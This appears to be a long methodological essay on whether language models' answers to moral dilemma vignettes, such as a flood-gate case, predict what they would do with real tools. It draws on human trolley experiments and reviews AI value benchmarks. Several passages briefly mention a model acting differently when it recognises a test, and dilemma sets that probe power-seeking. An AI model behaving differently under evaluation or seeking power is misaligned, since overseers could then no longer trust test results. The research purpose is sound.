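The four models in Himmelreich's study are versions dated between July 2024 and April 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations since. His percentages can't be used to predict how its newer models answer. A current model might not refuse the original prompt, and rewording the prompt might not change its response. To find out, a researcher would have to test every wording on the new model on several dates and publish the refusals along with the answers.

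## Whether an answer to a fictional case shows a disposition

If a model gave the same answer to the storm-tunnel vignette on every date, in every layout and under every rewording, the researcher would know how it answers the vignette. But the claim is about what it would do if it controlled the gates. Psychologists face the same gap between answers and actions in people, and a few have measured it by staging a real dilemma and comparing what people did with what they had said.

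### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, recruited 208 students at Ghent University. The students first answered ten trolley-style dilemmas online, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several. One to two weeks later, each student came to the laboratory alone and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to redirect the shock to the single mouse.

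No mouse received a shock, and the students learned this immediately afterwards. Fifteen of the 208 students did not turn up and one withdrew on seeing the cages, so 192 made the real choice. Another 83 students from the same pool completed the battery, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

Of the students with real mice in front of them, 84 per cent pressed the button, but only 66 per cent of those who read the description said they would. A researcher who relied on the description would therefore have underestimated the rate of action by 18 percentage points.

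A measure can get the average wrong and still rank people correctly, so Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students who approved more of sacrifice in the battery were more likely to press the button. With each extra point of approval, the odds of answering "yes" rose by a factor of 2.14 in the group that read the description (odds ratio 2.14, *p* = 0.030), and the odds of pressing rose by a factor of 1.35 in the group with real mice (odds ratio 1.35, *p* = 0.406). Starting from each group's average, one extra point would raise the share of "yes" answers from 66 to about 81 per cent, but the share of actual presses only from 84 to about 88 per cent. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior".

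Among the students who faced the choice, those who approved more of sacrifice in the battery pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable. Personality measures predicted the decision itself no better than the battery did. Students with more psychopathic traits approved more of sacrifice in the battery, as in earlier research, but were not detectably more likely to redirect the shock.

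### How strong the negative result is

An effect that is not statistically significant may still exist. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval for the real-life odds ratio of roughly 0.66 to 2.74, which includes both 1, which would mean no link, and the 2.14 found among the readers. Evans and Brandt (2019) formally tested whether the battery predicted the two kinds of choice to different degrees and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.32), but the study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one.

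Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in their reply that the comparison between the groups was badly underpowered. They stood by the result for the real mice because that group, on its own, had a 97 per cent chance of revealing a link as strong as the one among the readers. That figure is hard to reconcile with the width of the interval, which implies a chance of a little over 50 per cent. It seems to come from treating 2.14 as the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference on the battery. Apparently 2.14 was the effect of a one-point difference, and a standard deviation was only 0.7 points.

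The result also depends on how the ratings are scored. Students had also rated how appropriate it would be *not* to sacrifice the one person, and Bostyn and colleagues entered the two ratings separately. Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted one rating from the other, reasoning that a choice depends on how two options compare. The difference predicted the real choice with an odds ratio of 1.56 and a *p*-value of 0.077, and their Bayesian analysis found no evidence for or against a link. Bostyn and Roets object that subtraction loses information, since someone who approves of both options gets the same score as someone who approves of neither. They also fairly warn against reading much into a marginal result, but the same caution applies to their own null result.

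There is a further reason to expect a weak link even if people have strong dispositions. Each student made one real choice, and a single act is a noisy sign of a general tendency. If *r*ₓ is the reliability of the test and *r*ᵧ that of the behaviour, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*ₓ × *r*ᵧ)

The battery's ten items gave it a reliability of 0.86. If a single button press had a reliability of 0.3 and the underlying tendencies correlated at 0.6, the study would find a correlation of about 0.3. Bostyn and colleagues had good reason to say that the battery could not predict a given student's single decision, but much less reason to say that it was unrelated to how the student would act over many such occasions.

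### Judging, predicting and doing

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, object that the study never asked for a moral judgement about the mice. The battery measured how appropriate people found certain acts, but in the laboratory the researchers recorded what people did. The two may differ because one case is imaginary and the other real, or because people do not always do what they judge right. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to ask students in both groups whether redirecting the shock was appropriate.

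Bostyn and Roets answer other parts of this commentary but not that one, though their data contain a partial answer. The readers were also asked about action ("Would you press the button?"), and the battery predicted what they said. So approval of sacrifice was linked at least to *stated* action, and any weakening of the link in the laboratory would have to come from the situation being real. The study was too small to settle whether the link weakened at all.

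Colman and colleagues had compared all three things in experiments where children in a Ugandan orphanage stood to lose a meal. In one experiment, participants could make one child lose a meal instead of five, either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photograph of the single child into the path of the threat. More people judged it permissible to click the switch than to drag the photograph, which is the familiar difference between the switch and footbridge cases. But the proportions who actually clicked and dragged did not differ significantly. Judgements of rightness were still related to behaviour, so Colman and colleagues think hypothetical judgements probably have some predictive power.

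The meals also reversed the difference in levels:

| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Meals for children, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals for children, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People underestimated their willingness to redirect a shock and overestimated their willingness to redirect the loss of a meal. Bostyn and Roets point out that the orphanage would have had no extra meals without the experiment, and that the children were on another continent and would miss the meals weeks later. Those differences may well explain why the error changed direction. A general correction, such as adding 18 points to every vignette result, would not work, because the size and direction of the error depend on the harm and on how close the victims are.

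Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed in the shocks. On average, the students said afterwards they had been 55 per cent sure none would come, although only 12 had been completely sure. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results, and most students reported considerable discomfort. Calling this a real-life dilemma without qualification is still a slight overstatement, since the typical participant thought the harm had about an even chance of being real.

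### Painful shocks to people

Later experiments removed the deception. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 794 participants. Each participant faced three people with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock. The participant could let this happen or redirect the shock to the third person. The three people were working with the researchers, and the shocks were real.

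Bostyn reports in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that participants had answered a set of traditional dilemmas two weeks before the experiment, including one about a general who can bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. To redirect the shock in the experiment, they had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder, which is much more personal than pressing a button wired to a cage.

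This time hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The prediction was moderate according to the study's abstract, but "only very modest" according to Bostyn's account for general readers. By the usual convention in psychology, a moderate correlation is about 0.3, which would account for 9 per cent of the variation in what people did. A correlation of that size is useful for comparing large groups but leaves a lot of room for error in predicting what any one person will do. The researchers also varied how close participants were to the people who might be shocked, and whether those people were men or women. Neither had a significant effect on the choices.

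Participants then watched the shocks being given and faced the same choice again. About a third switched. Bostyn adds that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. For both statements to hold, the choices must have been quite lopsided. If the rounds were independent and a share *p* of people redirected the shock in each, the share who switched would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is one half for an even split and one third when *p* is about 0.79 (or 0.21).

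The explanations participants gave for switching suggest that they do have a stable disposition here. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly. Someone who shocks the single person in the first round and the pair in the second may be following one rule in both rounds, "nobody should suffer twice while others get off free", which can't be detected by classifying single choices as utilitarian or deontological. Other participants said that two people who suffer together at least have each other, or that they did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. The traditional vignettes had no earlier round for participants to take into account.

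### Dollars on the track

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested whether hypothetical answers predict real choices over a much longer interval. He recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier to play a game with real money. Each had a one-dollar bonus. In 15 scenarios, a trolley was about to destroy the bonuses of the participants on one track, and the player could pull a lever to divert it to another track, destroying the bonuses there instead. Dickinson then drew one scenario at random and carried out one player's decision.

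People whose earlier answers had always minimised the number of deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise the number of bonuses destroyed in every scenario where the tracks differed. But some of those scenarios had nothing on one track, so players only had to avoid pointless destruction. In the six scenarios with unequal numbers of bonuses on both tracks, which resemble the trolley problem more closely, the difference was 7 points and fell short of conventional significance. About 87 per cent of players minimised the loss in all six, which left little variation to predict. Losing a dollar also matters much less than a painful shock.

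The experiments with people support a limited use of fictional dilemmas. Answers help predict how individuals will act, though usually not by much for any single act. Dickinson calls the evidence from experiments with mice as victims mixed, citing a 2025 replication, and the original mouse study was too imprecise to overturn the positive results with human victims. Percentages are less trustworthy than rankings because people may act much more or much less often than they say they would. Real situations also involve considerations that the vignette left out, such as who has already been hurt.

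Plunkett and Greene think much of this argument misses the purpose of trolley dilemmas, which they regard as probes of processes that people share. They compare the complaint about prediction to faulting an optical illusion for failing to measure anyone's eyesight. Psychologists can learn about vision from an illusion that fools everybody, and about moral thinking from a contrast between the switch and footbridge cases that appears in nearly everyone. This is a good defence of the research Greene has in mind, but it doesn't support giving the same dilemmas to one respondent to learn what that respondent would do, as most studies of language models do.

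### A disposition depends on its circumstances

Sugar is disposed to dissolve, but only in water that is not already saturated, and nobody would test it by dropping a lump into syrup. For a model, the circumstances include everything in its context: the developer's instructions, the role it has been given, the tools at its disposal and what has happened so far. If P(act | *c*) is the probability that it performs an act in circumstance *c*, and *w*_c is the share of cases in which that circumstance occurs, its overall rate is

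P(act) = Σ *w*_c × P(act | *c*)

A test prompt is one value of *c*. Suppose, using invented figures, that the storm-tunnel model closes Gate 4 in 75 per cent of runs of the vignette. In deployment, it can reach a human operator in 90 per cent of emergencies, and in those it closes the gate on its own authority only 5 per cent of the time. In another 9 per cent, it cannot reach anyone and its sensor readings are doubtful, and it closes the gate 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 1 per cent, the facts are as clear as in the vignette, and it closes the gate 75 per cent of the time. Its overall rate is just under 9 per cent. This is consistent with the vignette result, which is accurate for the circumstance the vignette describes.

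One prompt is a good guide to the rest only if the probability changes little from one circumstance to another. That assumption is hard to defend given the effects of rewording that Himmelreich found in GPT-4o.

A disposition can be real even if it appears only in narrow circumstances. If a model reliably closes the gate when it cannot reach an operator and the readings are clear, that disposition is worth knowing about even if those conditions are rare, because those may be the cases in which people die. A prompt's resemblance to a test is also one of the circumstances, and a model that recognises a test may have a different disposition there than in ordinary use.

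### Answering about an act and performing it

For the Ghent students, the hypothetical and real cases clearly differed, because they ticked a box in one and sat beside a cage in the other. A language model produces text in both cases. To operate a gate, it writes a command in a prescribed format, which other software carries out. Its answer to a vignette is also behaviour. If a model writes "A" whenever it is given the storm-tunnel prompt, it is disposed to write "A" to that prompt.

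The useful distinction for a model is therefore between answering a question about an act and performing the act, whether with tools or for a user. "You should redirect the water" is only an answer when a researcher sends the prompt as a test, but the same sentence is advice when the prompt comes from an engineer facing the real decision, and Krügel and colleagues found that a chatbot's advice can influence people. A vignette in which a user asks for guidance can therefore closely resemble a real request, more closely than any questionnaire resembles the shock experiments.

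With tools the distance is greater. To close Gate 4, a model has to notice the danger, decide to act and carry the decision out:

P(closes the gate) = P(notices) × P(decides to | notices) × P(carries it out | decides to)

If the model notices the danger in 60 per cent of cases, decides to close the gate in 75 per cent of those, and completes the operation in 90 per cent of the cases where it decides to, it closes the gate about 40 per cent of the time. The vignette states the danger and ends when the model picks a letter, so it can only measure how often the model decides to close the gate once it knows about the danger. Even that measurement may be wrong, because "leave it open" and "close it" each take one letter under forced choice. In a control room, the gate stays open unless the model acts, and the model can also put off the decision by checking another sensor.

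The explanations for the gap between people's hypothetical answers and their actions do not carry over directly to models. Colman and colleagues suggest that people in a calm state fail to foresee how they will feel in a heated one. Bostyn and colleagues mention inexperience with such situations, and the wish to look virtuous, which may influence hypothetical answers more than actions. A model could show a gap without any heated state, because its developer may have trained it separately on questions about ethics and on operating software, and the ethics training may not govern how it operates software. The wish to look virtuous also has a rough counterpart if people rewarded the model in training for answers that sounded decent.

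It is just as hard to guess whether a vignette makes a model look more or less reluctant to act than it is. The meals experiment showed that vignettes don't always make people look more reluctant than they are, so there is no consistent human pattern to use even as a tentative assumption about models.

### What "revealed preference" means here

The phrase "revealed preference" makes this problem easy to miss. Economists distinguish the preferences people reveal by what they buy from those they only state. In studies of language models, both terms usually refer to something one step further from conduct, as the table shows.

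| Kind of evidence | From a person | From a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a general value | Agrees that fairness matters more than loyalty | Answers that privacy should come before security |
| Chooses inside a vignette | Says they would redirect the shock | Answers "A" to the storm-tunnel prompt |
| Advises someone who will act | Tells a friend to report a colleague | Tells a user to report a colleague |
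| Acts | Presses the button | Sends the command that closes Gate 4 |

An economist would call the first two rows stated preference, but studies such as that of Mahajan and colleagues call the first row stated and the second revealed. When these studies report that a model's stated and revealed preferences disagree, they have found that its answers to abstract questions differ from its answers to concrete ones. This difference also varies greatly with the permitted options. The finding is useful, but a reader who takes the terms in their ordinary sense will think that the model acted against its professed values.

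The reverse mistake, concluding that a model will act on its stated principles because its abstract and concrete answers agree, is more dangerous. In the mouse study, the statistically significant link was between answers to the battery and answers about a *description* of the mice, both given on paper. If Bostyn and colleagues had stopped there, they would not have learned what students do when the cages are in the room.

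Real conduct would not fully establish a model's preferences either, because what an act shows about preferences depends on what the agent believes. A model that closes Gate 4 may prefer to save the larger group, or it may have misread the roster and thought the side tunnel was empty. Vignettes have an advantage here because they state the facts, although a respondent may not accept those facts.

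### Value rankings as an early warning

The best case for prediction comes from Chiu and colleagues (2025), who built the collection of dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues later used. They reasoned that if strongly held values sometimes lead people to cause harm, a model's values might give early warning of its risky behaviour. Their procedure, LitmusValues, ranks the 16 values by how often a model's choices in the AIRiskDilemmas favour them. They then tested whether this ranking predicted two kinds of risky behaviour.

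The first kind was risky behaviour inside the dilemmas themselves, such as seeking power. Values did predict it, but the evidence is partly circular because both the ranking and the risky behaviour come from choices in the same collection of vignettes. This resembles using some answers in a questionnaire to predict others. It can show that a model's choices are consistent with each other, but not that the model would choose similarly outside the vignettes.

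The second outcome is more interesting: performance on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests on which a model does badly if it complies. Values again predicted the results, including values that look harmless, such as care. HarmBench is also a constructed test, but a model that writes instructions for causing harm has produced something harmful, whereas a model that picks option B in a story about power has only answered a question. This prediction therefore extends from the second row of the table above part of the way to the last.

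How strongly a correlation between value rankings and benchmark scores supports a claim about dispositions depends on how many models are compared and how else they differ. Each model has one score on a benchmark, so the effective sample size is the number of models, even if each has answered thousands of dilemmas. Models also differ in many ways besides their rankings. A developer who trains a model thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests will probably also train it on questions about values, and the ranking and the refusals would then move together without either causing the other. With 16 values to test, we would also expect about one to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone.

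An early warning does not have to identify causes, however. A doctor can use a blood marker without knowing why it rises with a disease, so long as it keeps doing so in new patients. Chiu and colleagues' ranking would likewise have to keep working for new models, including models trained by different methods. A correlation that exists only because today's developers train values and refusals together could disappear when a developer stops doing so. Even a ranking that correctly identifies the riskier of two models does not show in which circumstances that model will do harm.

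Neither the dilemmas nor HarmBench involves a long task, in which a model's own earlier actions become part of its circumstances. The second round of the shock experiment shows how much earlier actions can matter for people. The vignette always begins on the first day, whereas a model in charge of the tunnels for a year would have a log of previous floods, perhaps including one in which it had closed Gate 4 and a worker had died.

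## Test designs that try to meet the objections

Researchers have tried to fix the problems with forced-choice vignettes. Some talk to respondents about their answers, some let them give answers outside the two options, some grade the reasoning instead of the choice, and some replace the invented story with material from real life. Each design solves a problem but makes another part of the result harder to interpret.

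### Asking respondents what they meant

A survey can record that someone would push the man off the footbridge, but not how they imagined him. In 1958 the philosopher Benson Mates proposed a "Socratic questionnaire", in which the researcher follows a first answer with questions about borderline cases, counterexamples and awkward consequences. In *Socratic Questionnaires*, Hansen, Francis and Greening tried a mild version of this method in three experiments with 137 online conversations.

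A research assistant, working from a script, asked participants to judge several scenarios, explain their judgments, and respond to the news that some people disagree. Other participants answered the same questions in an ordinary survey. The first experiment included a trolley-like case at a nuclear plant, where killing one employee would prevent a meltdown and save a town. In one version the participant inserts material that kills a worker, and in the other they push a foreman into the cooling circuits. In the remaining scenarios, participants judged whether a remark about the colour of some walls was true and how long a game-show contestant needs to think before she knows an answer.

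Conversation made no consistent difference to the answers. In the nuclear plant scenario, more people accepted inserting the material than pushing the foreman, and the two formats gave similar results even when the researchers counted changes of mind. Only about 40 people took part in each format, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The other scenarios showed some differences between formats in the first two experiments, but these disappeared in the third, which offered everyone the same pay and task description.

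The transcripts are more revealing because they include participants' reasoning. One participant who would sacrifice the foreman said she had imagined him as a bad person, which made it easier. In 14 of the 40 conversations in the first experiment, people changed the wall scenarios, for instance by assuming that the speaker did not know what the walls were made of. In the game-show case, 66 of the 137 participants explained their answers only in terms of what a contestant *would* do, although the question was how long she *needs* before she knows. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these participants replaced an odd question with an easier one. A survey would have counted all these replies as answers to the question and story as printed.

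In the first experiment, a conversation took 48 minutes on average and cost $9, compared with about nine minutes and $2 for the survey. Participants may also try to please the person they are chatting with, and the experimenter has less control over what each participant reads.

A language model's explanations cost almost nothing to collect, but they are harder to trust than people's, as the mismatch between reasons and choices in Samway and colleagues' study suggests. People can also be wrong about their own judgments, but a researcher can check a model's explanation in a way that is impossible with people, by returning to the text before the answer, changing one fact and running the model again. Suppose the model's explanation for closing Gate 4 in the storm-tunnel dilemma is that the worker in the side tunnel might climb out. The researcher adds that the side tunnel has no exit. If the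 model now closes the gate less often, the assumption probably mattered. If it closes the gate just as often, that is evidence against the explanation, although the model may also have overlooked the new sentence.

The pushback also needs a control, because a model might change its answer whenever a user questions it. The researcher should challenge "close" and "leave open" equally often and check whether the model keeps one answer more often than the other.

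### Letting respondents leave the two options

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One is a compromise that keeps part of each original option's aim. The other reframes the problem, for example by bringing in a person or institution that the original options ignored. About half the dilemmas come from film plots and ask for advice, while the rest come from AIRiskDilemmas and put an AI system in charge.

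Earlier research with people suggested that extra options would matter. Choi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Ezio Di Nucci, in which people became much less willing to turn the trolley once they could sacrifice themselves instead. In a war dilemma studied by Guzmán and colleagues in 2022, 71 per cent of 1,745 participants chose a compromise at least once.

Five people and 15 models judged each of the 307 dilemmas. Each model was given five differently worded prompts, with the options shuffled. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which the majority choice was one of the two new options. The bottom row pools the published figures.

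| Who wrote the new options | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| *All 307 dilemmas* | *61.2* | *60.1* |

Models left the original options much less often than people did when a person had written the alternatives, and much more often when GPT-5 had written them. All 15 models showed this gap, including those from companies other than OpenAI. The bottom row alone does not show the gap, because the rates for models and people there are about the same.

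The two sets contain different dilemmas, so the comparison does not prove that authorship caused the gap. But if the gap arose only because GPT-5's set contained better alternatives, people should have chosen them more often too. GPT-5 had also written or reworded the original options in both sets. In the first set, models were therefore choosing between human-written alternatives and options in GPT-5's prose, and may have favoured that style. Adding two alternatives to a forced choice can thus introduce a bias towards whoever wrote them.

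The instructions also affected the results. Under the main prompt, models had to consider whether an option was ethical, whether it was feasible and whether it helped resolve the conflict, and the last criterion is practically a recommendation to compromise. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models tested chose the new options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66.1 to 53.4 per cent.

Choi and colleagues also report that, across both kinds of dilemma, models agree with people more often when people choose an alternative (about 67 per cent) than when they choose an original option (about 50 per cent). But the models chose alternatives 60 per cent of the time overall, so picking at random at that rate would have produced agreement of 60 and 40 per cent. The models exceeded those figures by about 7 and 10 percentage points, so they did no better relative to chance when people chose an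 alternative.

In another part of the study, models wrote the alternatives themselves. Raters generally preferred their suggestions to those of the human writers. For overall quality, GPT-5's compromises won 58 per cent of their comparisons and the human ones won 29 per cent. Two evaluators also scored the suggestions against checklists. GPT-5 scored 88.5 out of 100 for offering a workable way to trade off the two aims, and people scored 57.8, but the scores for feasibility within the scenario were much closer, at 85.3 and 80.0. The human suggestions are a modest standard for comparison, because the writers had a target of at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left about eight minutes per dilemma to write two inventive solutions.

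These results show that models can write a compromise when asked. To learn whether a model is *disposed* to look for one, a researcher would have to present only the two original options, leave the reply open and count how often the model proposes something else.

Extra options can also remove the conflict that made the dilemma informative. If the storm-tunnel prompt offered "(C) Divert the water into an empty car park", nearly everyone would choose it, and the researcher would learn nothing about how respondents weigh one life against five.

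Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict?*, give models six vignettes, such as one about a friend's corrupt fiancé and another about a sick niece at a quarantine barrier. Models choose from three options, one meant to be principled, one conformist and one avoidant, and justify their choice in writing. Five open models answered every vignette ten times, and an annotator sorted the 300 justifications into seven types, such as duty, care or fairness. No model kept to one kind of option or one kind of reason across the six vignettes.

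That need not be incoherent, since a sensible person may appeal to loyalty at a wedding and to fairness in a promotion. The labels are also doubtful, and a third option and a paragraph of explanation give the researcher more to misclassify. A guard who hides his sister and her sick child, and risks exile for it, counts as "avoidant". The principled option always appears as A in the published list, and Hota and Jokinen do not report shuffling the options, so a model with a habit of answering "A" might have looked principled. They acknowledge that they relied on a single annotator, did not check their labels with other people, and used loaded wording in some options, such as "fairness matters" in the option to expose a colleague's mistake.

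### Grading the reasoning

Researchers can assess how well a respondent reasons about a dilemma even if it has no agreed answer. MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released in October 2025, takes this approach. According to *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a newsletter article, more than 50 experts in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 criteria for each dilemma. The criteria cover whether the model identifies the relevant considerations, reasons systematically, weighs competing values logically, finds a way forward, and avoids recommending harm.

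On average, models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 77.5 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 41.5 per cent of those about weighing values against each other. Scores had almost no correlation with results on general tests of knowledge and programming. Researchers could not have learned either of these things from single-letter answers.

For the storm tunnel, one criterion might be that the reply recognises the worker's claim not to be killed, and another that it considers whether the sensors could be wrong. A reply can meet both whether it closes the gate or leaves it open. This largely avoids LaCroix's objection to scoring one option as correct, although the scoring still relies on the experts' idea of good reasoning. However, the city's engineers cannot tell from a high score what the model will do with the gate.

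In another part of MoReBench, models must reason within a particular moral theory. They averaged 64.8 per cent for utilitarianism and 65.9 for Kant's ethics, and did worse on the other three theories. These scores show only which theories the models handle best on request. A student can write better essays on Kant than on Aristotle without being a Kantian, and the scores likewise do not establish the "silent preference" for the first two theories that the newsletter infers.

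Good written reasoning would be evidence of a disposition if the same reasoning governed the choice. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, but none investigated whether a justification was the basis of the verdict. The test with the side tunnel's exit would begin to check this. A model that cites the number of workers as decisive should also answer differently when the number changes, and it should give the same consideration similar weight in a new story. Even then, the researcher would know only what governs the model's answers about gates, which may differ from what governs its use of them.

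### Using less curated material

Of the 69 papers, 37 used artificial dilemmas and only 14 used cases found in the real world. (Some used several kinds.) All but one had models give verdicts, and only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues judged that only one paper, from 2021, gave models a raw stream of information in which they had to find the morally relevant details themselves.

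They propose using such streams as the standard test material. An evaluator would give a model long stretches of the data that a working AI agent receives, together with the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, without cutting to the critical moment. The model would have to notice by itself that something morally important was happening. This goes further than the scenarios in which Kilov and colleagues buried the relevant facts, because there the model knew that each text contained something to find.

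This proposal has no results yet, and it has practical problems. If a tunnel system has one real emergency a month, collecting 100 takes more than eight years. Researchers will be tempted to plant emergencies in ordinary logs, but these may again look artificial. Someone also has to decide which events a competent observer should have noticed, and reasonable people may disagree about that as they do about verdicts. When a model fails, a long log makes it harder to tell whether it missed the roster, misread it or gave it no weight.

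Using everyday dilemmas is a more modest step. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options.

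For each pair of values *i* and *j*, the winning rate *R_ij* is the share of dilemmas between them in which the model chose the option behind *i*. A value's overall score is the plain average of its three winning rates:

*R_i* = (*R_ij* + *R_ik* + *R_il*) / 3

Growth scored higher than connection across all three models and all four forums. About 92.5 per cent of choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the options. Choices in Oh and Demberg's crash dilemmas were far less stable, but their study also used different models.

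The stories are real, but the model still had to pick one of two options and could not explain its choice. The dataset also summarises each dilemma and divides it into two options, so much of the highlighting remains. GPT-4o labelled the values and was also one of the models tested. Two annotators accepted 92 per cent of a sample of its labels, but each dilemma needs two correct labels, so if errors are independent, only about 85 per cent of dilemmas have both.

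The measured strength of the preference also depends on who posts. People may be more likely to ask strangers about leaving a dull job or a bad friendship when they have good reasons to leave. A model that judged every case on its merits would then often choose the option labelled "growth", even if it had no general preference for growth over connection.

### Matching repairs to faults

The table matches the main faults of the forced-choice vignette to repairs, including some from earlier studies.

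| Fault | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The story is far-fetched | Everyday dilemmas or records of real work | Less control over what differs between cases |
| The story points out what matters | Buried facts or unfiltered streams | Failing to notice and failing to care look alike |
| The model may know the story | New, unpublished scenarios | No earlier human answers to compare with |
| The text looks like a test | Natural requests and realistic surroundings | High stakes may still give the test away |
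| Only two answers are possible | A neutral option, a compromise or free text | Fewer clear choices, and sometimes no conflict left |
| Order, labels or "yes" and "no" affect the answer | Every arrangement, with the differences reported | Twice as many calls for each feature reversed |
| An average hides disorder | Separate results for each order and wording | No single headline figure |
| One choice fits several reasons | Versions with other consequences, and follow-up questions | More stories to write, and explanations that need testing |
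| Respondents misread the story | Conversation about the answer | Labour with people, and possible pressure to change the answer |
| The result depends on the date | Repeated sessions or a stored copy of the model | Weeks of waiting, or a restriction to open models |
| An answer is not an act | Simulated tasks with working tools | Expensive to build, and still simulated |

No design can include every repair, because some are incompatible. An unfiltered log is realistic, but it is hard to vary one fact in it at a time. Adding a compromise option makes the choice more natural but weakens the conflict between the options. Which faults matter most depends on the claim the test is meant to support.

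### A small study

A reader with access to one model could use the two harmful-act versions of the storm tunnel to test the limited claim that the model is more willing to close Gate 4 to save five workers than to save only some pumps. For this study, both versions also mention a human operator on duty who can work the gate in time.

Each version appears in four wordings that state the same facts, for example with the sentences rearranged or as a short status report. Two people who do not know the study's purpose should confirm that the wordings do not differ in any relevant way. Half the prompts offer two options, closing the gate or leaving it open. The other half add a neutral option, letting the operator decide, which is listed first in half the calls and last in the rest. With each option list, half the prompts put closing the gate before leaving it open, and half put it after. This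 gives 2 versions × 4 wordings × 2 option lists × 2 orders = 32 prompts. Running each prompt ten times on each of five dates, a week apart, gives 1,600 calls.

Every call starts a new conversation. Before the first session, the reader writes down the prompts, the settings, the scoring rule and the main measure:

*D* = share closing the gate for five workers − share closing it for the pumps

Refusals and replies without a choice stay in the total and get their own column. The reader also saves every reply in full, with the date, the model's version name and any configuration code the company returns.

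With invented results, the report might look like this, where each row covers 400 replies:

| Closing the gate saves | Options | Close (%) | Leave open (%) | Operator decides (%) | Refusal or no choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five workers | Two | 68 | 24 | – | 8 |
| Pumps | Two | 6 | 88 | – | 6 |
| Five workers | Three | 22 | 6 | 68 | 4 |
| Pumps | Three | 1 | 71 | 25 | 3 |

*D* is 62 points with two options and 21 with three. This model distinguishes lives from pumps in both cases, but with five lives at stake it usually hands the decision to the operator if it can. "The model closes the gate in 68 per cent of cases" would be a poor summary, because the figure falls to 22 per cent when the model can hand the decision over.

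The reader should also publish *D* for each wording, each order and each date. With two options and the figures above, the standard error would be about 5 points for one wording and 6 for one date if calls within a session are independent, so differences of a few points mean little. But if *D* were 60 under three wordings and 5 under the fourth, the average of 46 would not be close to any of them, and the reader should look for what the fourth wording changed.

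The results would still cover only one story, about a flood. If the budget allowed another 1,600 calls, it would be better to use them on a second story, perhaps about a hospital's power supply, than to repeat the first.
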